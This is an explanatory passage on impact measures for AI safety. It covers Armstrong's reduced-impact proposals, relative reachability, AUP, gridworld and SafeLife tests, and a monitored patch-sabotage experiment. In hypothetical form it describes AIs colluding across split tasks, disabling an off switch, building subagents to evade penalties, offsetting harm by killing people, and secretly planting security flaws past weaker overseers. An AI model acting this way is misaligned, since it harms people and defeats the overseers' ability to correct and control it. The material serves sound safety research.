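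Õ specifies that the gas typed the message, but not that it did so by luck. A commenter argued that when luck has odds of one in 10²⁴¹, the AI may instead conclude that aliens manipulated the gas or that the AI itself is in a simulation. An AI that thinks only its immediate surroundings exist might see no harm in destroying the rest of the world. In *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, a reply to Armstrong (2015), Christiano warned more generally that conditioning on extremely improbable events can produce strange beliefs. Shorter messages help a great deal, since two 32-bit coordinates have odds of about one in 2 × 10¹⁹. The first commenter proposed asking for one bit at a time, but another had warned that AIs working on separate parts of a problem could collude to send one larger message. Armstrong's later designs avoid the problem of improbable messages by making a useful message likely even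 without the AI.

One reader asked how the design improved on "boxing", which means confining an AI physically and giving it a single way to communicate. Armstrong admitted that his design currently differed little from a really well-boxed AI, apart from cases like the few extra paperclips. He called his method epistemic boxing. Another commenter made a better case for it, arguing that a physical box can leak through sound, electromagnetic waves or undiscovered physics, and that a smarter AI finds more leaks, while an AI with Armstrong's penalty has a reason to close them. Armstrong agreed that this was like having the AI design its own box.

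This defence depends on the AI keeping the penalty as it improves itself, and Armstrong and Levinstein worry that it may not. R is a number that the AI calculates with P', not a utility function that scores outcomes directly, so changing P' may change what counts as impact. They are only partly reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact should want its successors to share the commitment. If the code defines P' as whatever a particular physical box outputs, the AI can alter the box. Even changing how it prepares the inputs to P' could matter. Armstrong and Levinstein also cite the general argument that an agent tends to replace any goal that isn't a utility function. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong hoped that reduced impact could stop an AI from creating other agents to act for it, but warned that an imperfect definition of such agents may lead the AI to build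 one that falls just outside the definition.

### Announced success and divided coordinates

The paper describes two further ways to get useful work from a low-impact AI. One replaces the gas with something that can produce sensible messages, such as a person, a chatbot or a software copy of a human brain. This change alone would only make the AI imitate the substitute. So the designers ask for, say, financial advice, and if they have multiplied their fortune by ten a year later, they announce that the advice was good. The penalty then compares worlds in which they make this announcement, so the AI no longer has to give typical advice.

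In *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*, Armstrong (2015) describes the AI as the "luckiest chatbot". If it has to name the best performer among a thousand stocks, the substitute can pick one at random and succeed one time in a thousand. If the AI raises the chance of success to 90%, it incurs no penalty for the improvement, because the comparison covers only the worlds where the pick succeeded. The baseline is a world where somebody picked a lucky stock, which is far more ordinary than one where a gas typed a paragraph. If the AI instead forced the designers to announce a success that never happened, the future would differ from that baseline and the penalty R would rise.

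Christiano suggested a more direct arrangement. The AI stays off 1% of the time, and another 1% of the time it runs but the designers shred its output. A penalty for any detectable difference between these two cases discourages side effects. An evaluator sees the AI's output in another 1% of cases and a human's output in a further 1%, and a second penalty applies if the evaluator can tell them apart. The designers use the output as intended in the remaining 96%. This arrangement doesn't require anyone to sit in a sealed room or the AI to choose its answers from a fixed list.

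The other method divides a task between two AIs, Alice and Bob. This time the laser has to hit an asteroid. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate, and each acts as if the other is off. Alice reasons that the laser will miss without a correct y-coordinate, so giving the correct x-coordinate will have little impact. Bob reasons the same way about y. In fact both are almost certainly on, and together they destroy the asteroid. A commenter extended the trick to yes-or-no questions. One AI answers a hard but unimportant second question, and the other says whether the two questions have the same answer. People learn nothing about the original question until they combine the two answers.

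When Armstrong first proposed this in *High impact from low impact*, a commenter noticed that Alice would also assume the asteroid was going to hit, so she would ignore any harm that would come after that. She could run a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, as long as her investors wouldn't ask for their money before the asteroid hit. Others asked why designers who could control an AI's beliefs would need two coordinates. Armstrong answered that a false belief and reduced impact are each easier to define than "deflect the asteroid without undue impact", and that combining them gets the same result.

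Alice could also build a robot that behaves well if Bob is off and does anything at all if he is on. If the AIs can move around and meet, each has to explain away the sight of the other. Armstrong and Levinstein say that their behaviour then probably becomes undefined. When Armstrong announced the paper in 2017, Vanessa Kosoy questioned the need for the scheme. She argued that designers who had a formal model of the laser and the asteroid could put the problem to a safe mathematical oracle. If they had no such model, the AI would have to work out the physics itself, and even a "correct" x-coordinate might affect the world through a mechanism the designers never intended.

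## How later impact measures differ

Armstrong designed his penalties for a superintelligent AI that nobody could build, so he could test them only by argument. From 2018, other researchers tested impact penalties on reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes penalizing an agent for making states of its environment harder to reach. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) presents attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals.

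Both measures keep the form U − λR, but they apply the penalty at every step rather than once for the AI's whole existence. Krakovna and colleagues cite Armstrong and Levinstein for a baseline in which nobody ever switches the AI on. Turner and colleagues cite Armstrong and Levinstein for minimizing change to features of the environment.

| Measure | What is the baseline? | What counts as a difference? | How is the weight set? |
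|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, November 2013 | The AI never came on, and the gas typed its message | Evidence in the future slice that the AI ran | By hand, before the AI starts |
| Relative reachability | The agent does nothing at this step | States that become harder to reach | By trying eight values and keeping the best |
| AUP | The agent does nothing at this step | Any change in how well the agent could pursue other goals | By hand, after scaling the penalty |

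### From a world without the AI to a step without action

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that would happen without it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and illustrate it with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi, so the agent takes it off the belt. Armstrong's baseline avoids interference because the customer also eats the sushi in the world without the AI.

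A baseline in which the AI never acts creates another problem, called offsetting. Suppose an AI cures cancer. In the baseline, patients still die of cancer, so each survivor makes the actual world differ more from it. The AI can get its score for the cure and then lower its penalty by killing as many people as cancer would have killed.

Armstrong's coarse-graining penalty could reward an AI for curing patients and then killing them if the death rate is among its measurements. His output channel removes this incentive. If the AI sends the recipe for the cure along the wire, the penalty compares the result with a world where the gas produced the same recipe and the patients also survived, so killing them would make the two worlds differ more.

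Krakovna and colleagues test for offsetting with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is an agent that does nothing throughout, the baseline vase breaks, and the real agent is penalized at every later step that its vase is intact. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step (an invented number) and 18 steps remain. The agent scores 32 if it leaves the vase safe and 48 if it puts the vase back on the belt after two steps.

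Turner and colleagues' stepwise baseline is what would happen from the present state if the agent now did nothing. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays safe in the baseline as well. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for the rescue and keeps 49, and putting the vase back would add another penalty of 1. Likewise, once people have survived cancer, their survival is part of the baseline, so killing them would depart from it.

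However, this baseline includes the results of the agent's earlier actions, bad as well as good, so the agent loses its incentive to repair damage. It can also miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, nothing breaks at that step, and by the time the vase falls, the baseline already includes the fall. To catch such effects, the methods in both papers simulate what would follow if the agent acted or did nothing at that step and then stayed inactive. Turner and colleagues compare the results at one later time, while Krakovna and colleagues combine comparisons from all later times, giving less weight to distant ones.

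Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where inaction means a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the impact measure does not penalize the agent for spilling it. Following the road would be a better default, but someone has to define such a default for each task.

### From worlds to abilities

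Armstrong's penalties compare what two futures contain, while these later measures compare what the agent could still do. Relative reachability gives each state x a number between 0 and 1, reach(s, x), for how easily the agent can get there from state s. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away scores 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach scores 0. The penalty is the average loss over all N states:

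R = (1/N) Σ max[reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0]

where s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state. A simpler penalty would measure only whether the agent can get back to s′, but then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability gives a higher penalty for breaking more vases, but each additional vase adds less. Suppose a room holds a hundred vases, its state depends only on which are broken, and the measure ignores how long a state takes to reach. Breaking one vase makes half of the possible states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and breaking ten raises it to about 0.999. Breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could help, but someone would have to supply the weights.

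AUP replaces states with auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best total score that the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The penalty is

R = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

If the agent could score 10 and 20 on two auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and 6 and 22 after some action, that action has R = (4 + 2)/30 = 0.2. Dividing by the do-nothing total keeps R from depending on the goals' units.

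AUP penalizes gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve. Suppose operators are about to shut an agent down, and it can disable the off switch. AUP discourages this because the agent could achieve much more if it stayed on. A penalty on losses alone doesn't, because disabling the switch makes no state harder to reach. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also hinder useful changes.

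Armstrong and Levinstein also used many test goals, but they compared the expected outcome for each. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares how well the agent could achieve each goal if it tried. If a robot takes a master key and never uses it, the expected outcome for every goal may stay the same, so their penalty could be zero. AUP would still penalize the robot's greater ability to achieve those goals.

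AUP also adds up the changes instead of taking the largest, and its goals can be random rather than chosen to cover what people care about. Turner and colleagues reason that an action that affects the ability to pursue many goals probably also affects the ability to pursue the correct one.

### Tests in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in gridworlds, where an agent moves one square at a time. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs, scoring the intended behaviour as 1 and the unwanted behaviour as 0. In the sushi world, relative reachability and AUP both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two. In the vase world, most penalties led to offsetting when the baseline was doing nothing throughout, but none did with the stepwise baseline.

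For each penalty and world, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure hidden from the agent. These tests therefore show that a good weight existed, but not that designers could have found it without already knowing which behaviour was safe.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five gridworlds, where the agent had to avoid, respectively, pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, rescuing a vase only to put it back, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. AUP passed all five tests with 30 random auxiliary goals and λ = 0.67. It failed only the vase test when its penalty was measured against doing nothing throughout, and only the off-switch test when it penalized losses but not gains. The first version of relative reachability had both of these features and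 failed both tests. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalized gains.

They also suggested lowering λ until the agent becomes useful, which Armstrong and Levinstein warned against. This procedure is safer in a gridworld, where researchers can watch the agent fail and start again.

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a harder test and wrote that both measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. It should also leave green cells alone, but its reward doesn't depend on them.

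Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, ran AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the auxiliary goal. The agent then typically spent a million steps learning to pursue it and 3.9 million learning the real task, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final green cells with those that would have existed if the agent had never acted. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

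| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% as many |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as many |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

With a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP in the second and fourth tasks, but earned less reward. In the third task, where the world kept changing, it usually earned nothing. Comparing abilities, as AUP does, therefore helped most where the starting state was a poor baseline. AUP was more cautious with the penalty weight λ at 0.5 than at 0.1, and at higher values the agent stopped moving entirely.

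Turner and colleagues were surprised that one auxiliary goal worked well and four or eight worked worse, since more goals had helped in the gridworlds. They also noted that AUP would miss any distant effects that don't change the agent's own abilities.

### Objections that carry over

Armstrong and Levinstein noticed a problem with engineers who retry a failed start. The same problem arises with an idle agent if its operators respond by starting a backup AI, because any damage the backup would do is then part of the baseline. If the simulation runs only a few steps ahead, the operators have no time to start the backup, but delayed harm is also hidden. AUP is partly protected in another way, because a takeover by the agent would increase its own abilities, while a takeover by the backup would probably reduce them, so the two wouldn't cancel out.

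AUP's focus on the agent's own abilities opens a loophole, which Armstrong described in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). The agent can build a more powerful subagent to pursue its goal U. If the subagent obeyed orders, the agent could achieve much more, and the penalty R would be high. So the agent builds one that takes no orders and controls how much the agent can do. If the agent could have scored 0.4 on an auxiliary goal after doing nothing, the subagent helps or obstructs it until it can again score exactly 0.4. The subagent does the same for the other auxiliary goals, and R falls to zero even though the subagent is making large changes to the world.

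In an *Appendix* on how a subagent could become powerful, Armstrong wrote that the method also works when the baseline agent does nothing throughout. The penalty might still deter the agent from building the subagent if construction changes the agent's abilities before the subagent can hold them steady, which depends on how quickly the agent can build it. Armstrong's hypothetical detector doesn't share this weakness, because a subagent that remakes the world leaves evidence in the future slice whatever it does to its maker's abilities.

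A broader objection is that no useful impact measure can be independent of human values. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this is probably true, crediting the point to the researcher Rohin Shah and mentioning Armstrong's example of a bucket of water. Suppose a robot knocks the bucket into a swimming pool, so that nobody can recover the same water. This doesn't matter if the water came from a tap, but if a chemist spent a week preparing it, the robot has destroyed something valuable. A measure that ignores what people want has to treat the two cases alike, or distinguish them by some physical difference that happens to matter.

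Armstrong's coarse graining already depends on what designers think is worth measuring. His detector is closer to value-neutral, but it also penalizes harmless traces. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of these proposals, still called a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

One reply is that an impact measure can use some information about values without needing a full account of what people want. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that designers could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and use those tasks as its auxiliary goals. The measure would then penalize the agent for breaking vases, making messes and damaging machinery, without anyone listing each way it could do so. But the agent could still overlook the chemist's bucket if none of its training tasks involved chemistry.

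### A weight that changes during use

AUP and relative reachability both need someone to choose λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it automatically while the agent works. They replace AUP's auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any programs that score a proposed action. R is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a safe default. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

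new λ = old λ + k(loss − α)

Here α is the average loss the designers will accept, and k sets the size of the adjustment. With k = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to undo the effect of one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss can't exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. Their proof requires a default that is always safe and overseers whose combined scores distinguish every other action from it.

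The method was tested on 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, and for about half the issues it had secret instructions to insert a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it and four random files. The least thorough patch served as the safe default.

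| Method | Patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved | Issues a random mix would solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the share of flawed patches close to the target, but the penalty did little to separate sabotaged patches from sound ones. The last column, which is not in the paper, estimates the result of ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between the most thorough patch and the default, with odds that produce the same share of flaws. The overseers improve on this by at most 1.2 percentage points, or about four issues in 300.

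Using a random mix, though, would require knowing in advance how often the agent cheats, which Overman and Bayati's method doesn't require. When they raised the rate of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through a run, 6.1% of the chosen patches had flaws during that period, against a target of 5%, compared with 18.2% for a voting system with an adjustable threshold.

They also tested two text-based games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records unethical choices. With a 10% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game and from 30.0% to 8.2% in the other. The agent earned 91% and 76% as much reward as it did without a penalty.

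They compared their method with AUP, at a fixed λ of 0.2, in a gridworld where the number of animals changed with the seasons. Over 70 steps in summer, their agent did less harm than the AUP agent (61 against 88). In winter it did more harm (55 against 19), but it also visited more squares (36 against 19).

This way of setting λ depends on people surviving the mistakes used to make the system more cautious. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. Armstrong's AI might take over the world with its first harmful action, after which nobody could raise the weight.

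### Judging results against a baseline

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy use a world with no agent, much like Armstrong's baseline, to judge how well an agent has done. Let V be the expected value, by human preferences, of deploying the agent, and let V₀ be the value without it. They also define V⊥, the value of a future unrelated to what people want, such as a world with randomly arranged contents. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

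V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀

In their gridworld example, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0. An agent that reduces the value to 3.9 has destroyed half of what people would otherwise have had, so its performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5. An agent that breaks a vase and reduces the value to 7.7 is catastrophic to degree of only about 0.01.

By this standard, curing cancer is not a catastrophe, because it raises V above V₀, even though an impact penalty might count it as an enormous change. The definition can tell good changes from bad ones because V already contains human preferences. It therefore can't replace R in an AI whose designers don't know how to specify those preferences. Researchers could still use it in test environments to check whether a penalty prevents catastrophes.
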